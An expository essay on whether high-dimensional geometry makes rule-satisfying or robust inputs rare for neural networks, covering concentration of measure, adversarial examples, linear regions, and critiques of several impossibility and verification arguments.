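# Whether high-dimensional geometry makes rule-satisfying inputs rare for neural networks

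## What it means for most inputs to satisfy a rule

A neural network can classify nearly all photographs correctly and still fail when someone alters one by an amount too small to see. One family of explanations is geometric. A digital image is a list of thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where volume and distance behave quite differently than they do in two dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews several theoretical papers concluding that, under certain assumptions, failures close to ordinary inputs are unavoidable in such spaces. A looser version of the argument holds that the inputs a network reliably handles correctly must be rare. How much of this is true depends on what "rare" and "reliably" mean, and both words have more than one meaning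 in the literature.

### Networks, rules and error sets

A trained network is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns an output such as a label. The number n is the ambient dimension of the input space. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are one example of such inputs. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Dividing every byte by 255 turns the photograph into a point in the unit cube, the set of all lists of n = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Every point in the cube is also an image, but nearly all of these images look like random static.

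A rule is a condition on what the network outputs for a given input, such as "gives the correct label" or "never outputs X". The inputs on which the network f meets the rule form the rule-satisfying set, S. The remaining inputs form the error set, E.

Every input under consideration must either satisfy the rule or break it. "Gives the correct label" therefore doesn't work as a rule for static, which has no correct label. Researchers who formally verify networks avoid this problem by adding a precondition that specifies which inputs count. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) works through a toy network with two inputs. The precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output must not fall below zero. On a grid with spacing 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs (87.7%) break the rule, so about an eighth satisfy it.

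### A fraction needs a measure

The figure of 87.7% depends on a choice to count every grid point once. If the device that feeds the network only ever sent inputs from the eighth of the grid that satisfies the rule, the network would never break the rule in use. In a continuous space, counting doesn't work, since S and E will usually both contain infinitely many points. The fraction of inputs that satisfy the rule is undefined there until someone picks a measure μ, which assigns weight to the regions of input space so that the total is 1. The compliance fraction is then μ(S), the share of inputs under μ that lie in the rule-satisfying set.

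The uniform measure weights each region in proportion to its volume. For CIFAR-10, sampling from it means choosing each of an image's 3,072 values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which produces static. The measure requires no data and is convenient for proofs. But it gives photographs almost no weight, so a network could mislabel every photograph and still have a compliance fraction indistinguishable from 1 if it satisfied the rule on static.

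Users usually care about the distribution of inputs that the network receives in use. Nobody can write that distribution down, so researchers estimate the compliance fraction from a sample. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This percentage estimates the network's compliance fraction only for photographs like those in the test set.

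Sampling works poorly when violations are very rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models, which read a string of text fragments called tokens and predict the next one. They asked how often a model would predict one particular token on inputs drawn from each of eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters and random English words. They chose tokens whose probability lay between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand, so the compliance fraction for the rule "never outputs this token" is at least 0.99999. A tester who runs the model 65,536 times, the limit Wu and Hilton set for their methods, will most likely see no violation. Wu and Hilton care about such rare events because they can become far more common when the input distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

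When an adversary searches for violations, the risk depends on how far the search may go. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of limits on the attacker. At one end, the attacker is given a random input from the data and may make only changes that no human could detect. At the other end, the attacker may submit any input. An unrestricted attacker needs only one point of E, the set of violating inputs, so a compliance fraction of 0.99999 protects against this attacker only if such a point is hard to find. An attacker who must stay near a given input succeeds only if E comes close to that input, so measuring protection against this attacker requires a different fraction.

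### Obeying a rule with a margin

The reliable fraction is the share of inputs, under μ, for which the rule holds at the input and at every point within distance ε of it. The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. Writing E_ε for the ε-expansion of the error set,

compliance fraction = 1 − μ(E)

reliable fraction = 1 − μ(E_ε)

E_ε contains E, so the reliable fraction cannot exceed the compliance fraction. Papers use different names for these quantities. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses "error-region risk" for one minus the reliable fraction, which equals the ordinary error rate when ε is zero. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls the reliable fraction "adversarial robustness" and computes it for clean photographs. Its "corruption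 robustness" is a compliance fraction for photographs with random noise added, so the two numbers are computed under different measures and can't be compared directly.

The fraction of points that obey a rule can be much larger than the reliable fraction, even in a unit square under the uniform measure. Suppose the error set consists of ten vertical stripes, each 0.001 wide, with their centres 0.1 apart and the outermost centres 0.05 from the sides. The stripes cover 1% of the area, so 99% of points obey the rule. With a required margin of ε = 0.03, each stripe widens to 0.061 and the ten together cover 61% of the square, which leaves a reliable fraction of 39%. At ε = 0.05, the reliable fraction is zero.

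Suppose the same 1% of errors instead forms a single band along the left edge of the square. A margin of 0.03 widens the band from 0.01 to 0.04, so 96% of the square remains reliable. The compliance fraction is 99% in both arrangements. In two dimensions, we can therefore infer little about the reliable fraction from the compliance fraction without knowing how the errors are arranged. The theorems on set expansion matter because in some high-dimensional spaces no arrangement of the errors is as harmless as that band.

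### Distances and adversarial examples

Whether one input is "within distance ε" of another depends on how distance is measured, and three measures are common. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that most work on images uses ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of zeros and ones and use the ℓ0 distance, which they call Hamming distance.

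The choice of distance matters a great deal, because a change can be tiny in one distance and as large as possible in another. Turning one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 image white changes three coordinates, each by the full range of 1, so the ℓ0 distance is 3, the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √3, or about 1.73. Shifting every coordinate of the same image by 8/255, a barely visible amount, gives an ℓ0 distance of 3,072 and an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03, but an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, almost the same as for the single pixel. For comparison, two random points of the cube are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin treat the sense in which a change is "small" as a matter of choice, and none of the three distances matches what a person would notice.

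An adversarial example is an input changed by a small amount so that the network breaks the rule. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave these inputs their name and reported producing them for every image classifier studied. One comparison in the paper shows why searching for errors and sampling at random give such different results for the same network. A small network was trained to read handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changes chosen to mislead it, with a root-mean-square size of about 0.065 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. Bastounis and colleagues explain this geometrically. In high dimension, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including the damaging one, so most of a random change does not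 move the input in the damaging direction.

Some authors, including Gilmer and colleagues, use "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary one. The geometric arguments need the narrower sense because they concern distance from a starting point. Within that sense, Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions, which differ in whether the network's output at the changed input is compared with its output at the original input, the true label of the original, or the true label of the changed input. Only the last guarantees that the changed input lies in E. The distinction rarely matters for photographs, since the network is usually right about the original and a tiny change doesn't alter the true label, but it matters a good deal for some of the theorems.

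### Two effects of high dimension

Arguments about high-dimensional inputs draw on two facts that are easily confused. One is the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of volume and of the number of cells as dimensions are added. Cutting each side of a square into ten parts gives 100 cells, but doing the same to the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 cube gives 10^3072, so any test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Small differences in length also become large differences in volume. A square with sides of 0.99 fills 98% of the unit square, whereas a cube with sides of 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions fills about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the unit cube. These facts describe the sizes of sets, but they don't determine which cells contain errors or how far a typical input is from the nearest error.

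In some high-dimensional spaces, if a set holds at least half the measure, its ε-expansion (all points within distance ε of the set) covers nearly all of the space, even when ε is small. This property is called concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can remain outside the ε-expansion of such a set, so a value near zero means that nearly every point is within ε of any set that holds at least half the measure.

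Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example using a point chosen uniformly at random on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The point's first coordinate is its height above the equator. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared height averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative is at least a with probability at most its average divided by a. Applying this to the squared height with a = 1/√n shows that the point is at least n^(−1/4) above or below the equator with probability at most 1/√n. For n = 3,072, fewer than 2% of points are more than 0.135 from the plane of the equator, on a sphere where two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Expanding the southern hemisphere by 0.14 would therefore make it cover more than 99% of the surface. The bound is crude, since the root-mean-square height is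 only 0.018.

Suppose the two hemispheres are two classes and a network labels every point correctly. Nearly every input is then a short step from a point with the other label, so nearly every input has an adversarial example, if that means a nearby input on which the network's output changes. But the error set is empty, so for the rule "gives the correct label", judged at the changed input, the compliance fraction and the reliable fraction are both exactly 1. A theorem that most inputs are close to a boundary therefore implies that most are close to an error only with some further assumption about the errors.

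Concentration also depends on the space, its measure and its distance. The sphere with the uniform measure has it, but whether photographs do is an empirical question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents a result of this kind for the sphere as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

"Few inputs reliably satisfy the rule" can therefore be either of two claims:

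- **Few inputs obey the rule.** The compliance fraction is small under a stated measure.
- **Few inputs obey the rule with a safety margin around them.** The reliable fraction is small under a stated measure, for a stated distance and a stated ε.

If few inputs obey the rule at all, then few obey it with a margin. But many inputs can obey the rule even when few obey it with a margin, as the ten stripes show. Concentration theorems are relevant to the claim about margins. They start from a set of known measure and bound how much of the space can lie far from it. They cannot establish that few inputs obey the rule, because the size of the error set is one of their assumptions.

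## Whether the rule-satisfying set has a small volume

A simple argument supports the claim that few inputs obey a rule, even without a margin. Suppose an input satisfies the rule only if it meets k conditions, each of which holds with probability q. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so knowing whether some hold gives no information about the others. The compliance fraction is then q^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With q = 0.99 and one condition for each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the fraction is 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14. For half of all inputs to comply, each condition would have to hold with probability about 0.9998.

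### When the probabilities multiply

Some rules do have a satisfying set with a small volume. One example is the rule that a network's output must be at least 0.01, when the network outputs the smallest coordinate of an image. Under the uniform measure, the coordinates are independent and each is at least 0.01 with probability 0.99. Multiplying these probabilities therefore gives the exact volume of the satisfying set, which is close to zero when the image has many coordinates.

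Suppose the network and rule stay the same, but the inputs are now flat grey images, each with a single brightness chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Every condition still holds with probability 0.99, but all 3,072 hold or fail together, so 99% of inputs comply. Dependence can also lower the fraction. If the failures of different conditions never overlap, a hundred conditions that each fail on 1% of inputs leave no compliant inputs. So once k reaches 100, we can conclude from q and k alone only that the compliance fraction lies between 0 and q. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so conditions on separate pixels are far from independent.

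The form of the rule matters just as much. Suppose the measure is still uniform, but the network outputs the average coordinate instead of the smallest, and the rule requires an output of at least 0.45. This rule also depends on all 3,072 coordinates. The average of so many independent values is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.005, and by Hoeffding's inequality at most about 2 images in 10 million break the rule. Neural networks are built largely from weighted sums, and a sum can stay large when a few of its terms are small.

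Applying the product argument to a rule such as "gives the label airplane" requires breaking the rule into many conditions and showing that they are close to independent under the measure used. High dimension alone doesn't guarantee such conditions. Arguments that multiply an agent's chance of success over many steps have the same gap.

### Scores that hardly vary

Classifiers usually compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. A threshold rule requires a score to be at least some value θ. How often random inputs satisfy the rule depends on how much the score varies, and concentration of measure can greatly limit that variation.

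A function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes f by more than L × r. In other words, L is the function's greatest rate of change. Let M be the median of f over the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, so that f is at most M on at least half of the sphere. Every point within distance t/L of that half has a value of at most M + t. The points where f exceeds M + t therefore lie outside the expansion of a set that holds at least half the measure, and their share is at most α(t/L), where α is the concentration function. On this sphere α(ε) is at most exp(−(n − 2)ε²/2), which gives

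P(f > M + t) ≤ exp(−(n − 2)t² / (2L²))

The same bound applies to values below M − t. Mathematicians call this result Lévy's lemma.

For n = 3,072, t = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is about 2 × 10^−7. A score with L = 1 can vary by up to 2 over the sphere, because opposite points are 2 apart, but it stays within 0.1 of its median M on all but about 4 points in 10 million. Nearly every point therefore meets a threshold below M − 0.1, and almost none meets one above M + 0.1. The compliance fraction can be intermediate only if the threshold lies between those two values.

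For L = 10 and the same t, the bound is 0.86, which is useless because at most half of the points lie above M by the definition of the median. The steeper score may still be nearly constant relative to its possible range, since the bound depends only on the ratio t/L. Its values could span an interval of length 20, yet it stays within 1 of its median on all but 4 points in 10 million. But if the threshold is only 0.1 from the median, we can no longer tell from the lemma whether most points comply.

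For a smooth enough score, high dimension pushes the compliance fraction towards 0 or 1, depending on the threshold. No theorem could show that rule-satisfying sets are small in general, because the negation of a rule is also a rule. If only a small fraction of the sphere satisfies "the score is at least θ", then the rest of the sphere satisfies the negation, "the score is below θ".

The lemma suggests that when a sufficiently smooth classifier with ten labels receives random inputs, each label's score stays near its own median. If one median is clearly the highest, nearly every random input gets the same label. The rule "never outputs cat" then has a compliance fraction close to 0 if that label is "cat" and close to 1 otherwise.

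### Trained classifiers on uniform noise

Measurements on random static can be hard to interpret. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) sampled inputs uniformly from the whole input cube to estimate the size of a network's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. Their networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, or CIFAR-10 photographs. At each sampled point they ran the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts every coordinate up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss (the error measure used in training). If the label changed, they counted the point as lying within ℓ∞ distance ε of the boundary. They used values of ε between 0.0005 and 0.002.

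Sampling was accurate enough, since with 100,000 points the chance of misestimating the share by more than 0.01 is about 2 in a billion, whatever the dimension. The difficulty came from the attack, which needs a gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes. In networks trained well past their best test performance, points away from the boundary increasingly had gradients so small that the computer recorded many of them as zero. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to the network's function having converged far from the boundary. Because noise made the whole-cube measurements less informative, they left them out of their main comparison and used samples near the training data and between classes instead.

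Vanishing gradients are only weak evidence that a classifier gives large parts of the cube one label with near-total confidence. The loss gradient also vanishes when the final conversion of scores into probabilities saturates, even if the scores are still changing, and a failed attack doesn't show that the boundary is far away. The experiment was designed to measure closeness to a boundary, not the share of static that each label receives or the share that a network labels above a set confidence.

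### Linear regions

Another attempt to show that safe inputs are rare starts from how networks are built. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the network computes a single linear function. The surfaces where neurons switch divide the input space into linear regions. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that nonlinearities occur only at the boundaries between these regions.

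The maximum number of linear regions is typically exponential in both the number of inputs and the number of layers, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024). But Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that this maximum is a poor guide to ordinary networks. They start from a known construction in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the structure. The minimum is one region, which a network of any size has when all its weights and biases are zero.

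Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They also trained networks on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The number of regions along a line began close to the number of neurons, dipped early in training and rebounded, but never moved far from its starting value.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extended the count to higher dimensions. It counts activation regions, the pieces of input space on which every neuron keeps its on or off state, which are at least as numerous as linear regions. For a network with n inputs and at least n neurons, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most (T × neurons)^n / n!, where the constant T depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. The bound has no separate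 exponential dependence on depth, but it is still extremely large when n is in the hundreds. On a two-dimensional slice, the expected number of regions is about half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that some of the experiments suggest slightly more regions in shallow networks than in deep ones.

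Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derived the expected number of kinks, the points where the output's slope changes, for a wide random network with one input. With a common choice of weight variance and a bias variance of 1, their formula gives about 0.61 kinks between −1 and 1 for each neuron in the first hidden layer, 0.50 for each in the second and 0.44 for each in the third. Each later layer adds to the total number of kinks rather than multiplying it. On a small medical dataset, training made neurons switch on or off less often along lines between two cases of the same class and more often along lines between classes, so the formula for random weights may not describe a trained network near its data.

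Gaines and Bi proved that in a network with d input dimensions, a linear region has at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of the network's width or depth. Counting the regions exactly remains infeasible for most networks. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer, and found several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature.

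The number of inputs close to a boundary depends more on the total area of the boundaries than on the number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights this area, per unit of volume, grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The inputs within a distance δ of a boundary therefore fill a share of the space at most proportional to δ times the number of neurons. In the MNIST experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary, multiplied by the number of neurons, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 before, during and after training.

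### Yao's bound on safe inputs

Jasper Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, treats region boundaries as places where a network fails catastrophically. A universal approximator is a type of network that can come as close as desired to any continuous function if it is large enough. The central quantitative theorem considers such a network with d inputs and complexity C, for example its number of neurons or parameters. For any positive ε and δ, it states that the share of inputs at which the network is "(ε, δ)-safe" is at most

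K exp(−αC/δ^d)

Here K is about 1, and Yao estimates α as the logarithm of the number of linear pieces in a neuron's response, which gives 0.69 for ReLU. The paper doesn't formally define (ε, δ)-safe, but its proof sketch uses the condition that a ball of radius δ around the input avoids all the boundaries, so the theorem is about a reliable fraction with margin δ.

According to the sketch, the number of regions is exponential in the number of neurons, and catastrophes occur at the boundaries between regions. The probability that a ball of radius δ misses every boundary then falls exponentially as the boundaries become denser. Yao attributes the factor 1/δ^d to the volume of the ball.

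That factor makes the formula's share of safe inputs fall towards zero as δ shrinks. The share must rise instead, because a smaller ball fits more easily between boundaries. The volume of a ball is proportional to δ^d, not 1/δ^d. A more detailed bound later in the same paper does allow the unsafe share to go to zero along with δ.

A small example shows how large the error is. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the boundaries between regions consist of at most 100 straight lines. Inside a disc of radius 1, the points within 0.001 of a given line form a strip at most 0.002 wide and 2 long. The strips have a total area of at most 0.4, and the disc has an area of about 3.14. At least 87% of the disc is therefore safe, even if crossing any line counts as a catastrophe. With C = 100, Yao's formula allows a safe share of at most exp(−69,000,000).

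Yao also uses a related formula to calculate the maximum complexity a two-input network can have if 99% of inputs are to be safe with δ = 0.001. The result is about 0.00003, and the paper concludes that no non-trivial network can meet this standard. But a network with a single hidden neuron meets it easily, because it has at most one boundary line and the strip around that line covers only about 0.13% of the disc. This network's complexity is thousands of times the calculated maximum.

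### Why a region boundary is not a failure

Even with a corrected formula, the argument would still depend on treating region boundaries as failures. When an input crosses a boundary, the output's slope changes but the output doesn't jump. For example, if a score is 5 at the boundary and its slope changes from 2 to 3, the rule "the score is at least 0" holds on both sides. A network can also fail badly without any region boundaries. A purely linear classifier has only one region and can still mislabel half of its inputs.

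Measurements of MNIST networks support the same point. For a network of 192 neurons, the range that Hanin and Rolnick found implies an average distance of only 0.002 to 0.008 to the nearest region boundary. Results were similar for random points, training images and test images. Yet their networks labelled 95% to 98% of test images correctly. In the 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the changes to digits that reduced accuracy to zero had a length of about 1.8, more than 200 times the distance to the nearest boundary. That experiment used a different network, but the gap is too large to treat inputs near a region boundary as if they were near an error.

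Hanin and Rolnick point out that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a region boundary probably lie in the same region and are unlikely to get different labels. This connects region boundaries to robustness by giving a rough minimum for the distance to an adversarial example, but it doesn't give the maximum that Yao needs.

### Singularities of smooth functions

To cover networks with smooth neurons, Yao uses singularity theory, the study of points where a smooth map is degenerate. Yao cites a theorem of Hassler Whitney to claim that almost every smooth function has a dense set of singularities, meaning that every ball, however small, contains one. Yao then argues that because large networks can approximate all smooth functions, they must almost always have dense catastrophes too.

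In the standard theory, by contrast, the singularities of a typical smooth map are not dense. They form a set of lower dimension than the input space, which has no volume, and around almost every point there is a ball that avoids it. For a typical smooth function with a single output, the singularities are isolated points where the gradient is zero. For a typical smooth map from the plane to the plane, Whitney's theorem shows that they form curves of "folds" with isolated "cusp" points on them. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y³ + xy) is singular exactly on the parabola x + 3y² = 0.

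At a singularity, the gradient of the score is zero, so a very small change to the input affects the score less than it would elsewhere.

The step from functions to networks also fails, because universal approximation means only that for every continuous function, some network comes close to it. These functions include constant and other well-behaved ones, so it doesn't follow that a particular network resembles a badly behaved function, or that most networks do. "Almost every", in singularity theory, also refers to a topological notion of typicality rather than a probability. A probabilistic claim would require a distribution over functions, and the theorem would have to hold for the distribution that training produces.

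### Large networks that stay safe

The bound should hold for every sufficiently complex network, so one family of large, safe networks is enough to refute it. The simplest such family is the constant networks. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. If that output meets the rule, the reliable fraction is 1 for any margin and any number of neurons.

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can't change its output by more than δ when the input moves by δ. If (ε, δ)-safe means that such a move changes the output by at most ε, every input is safe whenever ε is at least δ, regardless of the network's size. Such a network can still separate inputs. This matters because Yao might object that a constant network is useless, since another theorem in the paper is limited to networks that perform useful tasks.

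An even more direct counterexample is any small network that performs its task well, padded with a billion neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. The padding greatly increases the complexity C, but the network computes exactly the same function, so its reliable fraction doesn't change. The number of neurons or parameters therefore cannot by itself determine how many inputs are safe.

Yao acknowledges the tension with experience and says that networks work in practice because data occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the input space, so a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe. This defence replaces the uniform measure with the distribution of data. The theorem doesn't establish that failures are rare for typical data or that they are common elsewhere, though both may well be true.

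### Counting policies instead of inputs

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), an earlier paper by the same author, makes a similar-sounding claim, but about policies. It states that perfectly safe policies make up at most a 2^(−2^m) fraction of all policies, where a policy is a complete function from inputs to outputs. Here m is the system's expressiveness, meaning that for any m inputs, the system can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

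The proof counts 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions and assumes that exactly one of them is safe. The safe fraction is then 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 10^−308 for m = 10.

The first number in this count doesn't match the paper's definition. With m inputs and two possible answers to each, there are 2^m patterns. 2^(2^m) is the number of functions on strings of m bits, because there are 2^m such strings. Under the paper's definition, the safe fraction for m = 10 would be 1 in 1,024.

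The assumption that only one function is safe matters more. It means the rule fixes the answer to every input. If the rule constrains only r inputs and allows either answer elsewhere, the safe fraction is 2^(−r), however many other inputs there are. This is the product argument again, with q = 1/2 and one condition for each constrained input. The conditions are independent because all functions are assumed to be equally likely.

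Even a correct count would give no information about the compliance fraction of any one policy. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs and a policy gives a forbidden answer to one of them. The count classes this policy as unsafe, along with policies that fail on every input, but its compliance fraction is above 99.9%. Perfect policies can therefore be extremely rare among all functions even if the policy in use fails on almost no inputs.

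Training also doesn't choose functions uniformly. There are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten labels to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and only about one in 10^8,600 of them is at least 94.78% correct, the accuracy of the network that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined. If training drew an assignment at random, we would expect about 10% accuracy and would never see such a network. The counting argument that makes safe policies seem unobtainable would therefore also rule out accurate image classifiers, which training does produce.

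The work on linear regions gives this objection limited support. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish the functions that an architecture can express from those that it has a reasonable chance of learning. Even when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task that should favour complicated functions, the number of regions stayed close to its value before training and far below the maximum. This shows that training reaches an unusual part of the space of functions, but not that the functions there are safe.

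Yao also reports a simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, of which 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 0.01. The paper presents this as support for another theorem, that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all possible weight settings. But random sampling should essentially never hit a set of measure zero, and this simulation found 186 such policies. The most common hazard probabilities were around 0.05 to 0.08, so many of these untrained policies were already safe on more than 90% of inputs.

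The proof of the measure-zero theorem has its own gap. It relies on the claim that if a network's safety margin is greater than the required ε, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can bring the margin below ε. But the proof also includes the claim that the margin varies continuously with the weights, which means that a small enough change leaves the margin above ε. Each such network is therefore inside a ball of safe weight settings, which has positive volume.

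### Proof and rarity

Part of *The Alignment Trap* concerns how hard it is to verify that a policy is safe, which is a separate question from how many safe inputs there are. The paper turns a logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a policy that fails exactly on the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that the policy never fails then means checking that the formula is always true, which is a famously hard problem. If the formula has 30 variables and is false in just one case, the policy obeys the rule on all but one of about a billion inputs. Having so few errors to find can make verification very hard.

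*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment depends on behaviour over an open-ended set of inputs, though it can have any two of these properties. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The argument relies partly on known hardness results for verifying neural networks and partly on the fact that a finite number of tests can't determine how a system behaves on every remaining input.

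The paper's main example uses a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its compliance fraction, the share of inputs on which it outputs 1, is at least 95%. A threshold of 0.04 gives 96% and passes, while 0.06 gives 94% and fails. The two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart. Any n test points chosen in advance leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more, and the alignment boundary could lie inside it.

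Both systems comply on the great majority of inputs. The tester does not know for certain which side of 95% each is on, but estimating the fraction is much easier than certifying it. About 8,000 random inputs would distinguish 96% from 94% with less than a one in ten thousand chance of error. The example also depends on the tester seeing only outputs, since anyone who could read the threshold directly could tell which side of 95% a system is on with one comparison. Agarwal accepts that statistical assurance is possible if one gives up the guarantee of never certifying a misaligned system.

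An experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference between obeying a rule and being proven to obey it. Agarwal trained a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. It reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. A fast, sound verifier then computed guaranteed lower limits on the output over ten boxes of increasing size within this square. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Over the whole square, the guaranteed limit was only 0.0002. The network's actual minimum there may be higher, because the verifier's limits become looser as the box grows. The verifier can therefore fail to certify a region even when every input in it obeys the rule.

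## How a small error set comes to lie near almost every input

A network can obey a rule on all but a billionth of its inputs and still have an error close to nearly every one of them. In a space with concentration of measure, a small error set comes near most points however it is arranged, whereas in the unit square it needs a special arrangement, such as thin stripes. Isoperimetric inequalities measure the strength of this effect by giving the least amount by which a set of a given size can grow when expanded. The oldest is that, in the plane, a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area, so it gains the least area from a border of width ε.

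### Lévy's inequality on the sphere

On the surface of a sphere, the sets that grow least are caps. A cap is the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut, so a half-sphere is also a cap. Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality implies that if a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half-sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this with a bound for the half-sphere. If H is half of the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and distance runs along the surface, then

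μ(H_ε) ≥ 1 − (π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about −15.4, so at most 1.3 × 10^−7 of the sphere lies outside the expansion. The exact share for a hemisphere is about 1.5 × 10^−8. A step of 0.1 is short on this sphere, where two random points are typically 1.57 apart along the surface. On a three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, expanding a hemisphere by the same step leaves 45% of the surface uncovered.

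This form of the inequality applies only to error sets that fill at least half the sphere, and a network with that many errors would be of little use. Smaller sets also grow quickly, which is easiest to calculate for Gaussian noise.

### Smaller error sets under Gaussian noise

Take an image that the network labels correctly, and make noisy copies by adding an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. Let p be the share of noisy copies on which the network breaks the rule, so that the compliance fraction under this measure is 1 − p. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t, and Φ^(−1) for the inverse of this function. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the 1970s:

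P(the nearest error is within ε of a noisy copy) ≥ Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = σΦ^(−1)(1 − p). Therefore, for any network with p below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σΦ^(−1)(1 − p). For p = 10^−9, this bound is about 6σ.

This bound is the same in any number of dimensions, but noise moves the image farther when there are more of them. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, which is about 55σ in 3,072 dimensions and 1.7σ in three. If noise in 3,072 dimensions produces an error once in a billion copies, at least half of the copies have an error within about 6σ, even though the noise moved them about 55σ from the original image.

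The inequality also limits the reliable fraction at other margins. For p = 10^−9:

| Margin ε | Share of copies that obey the rule | Share that obey it with margin ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999999% | 99.9999999% |
| 3σ | 99.9999999% | at most 99.9% |
| 6σ | 99.9999999% | at most 50% |
| 9σ | 99.9999999% | at most 0.13% |
| 12σ | 99.9999999% | at most 0.0000001% |

The middle column doesn't change, because the error set has measure p throughout. Errors are no more common than before, even though almost every noisy copy is near one. A tester who tried a million noisy copies would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no errors.

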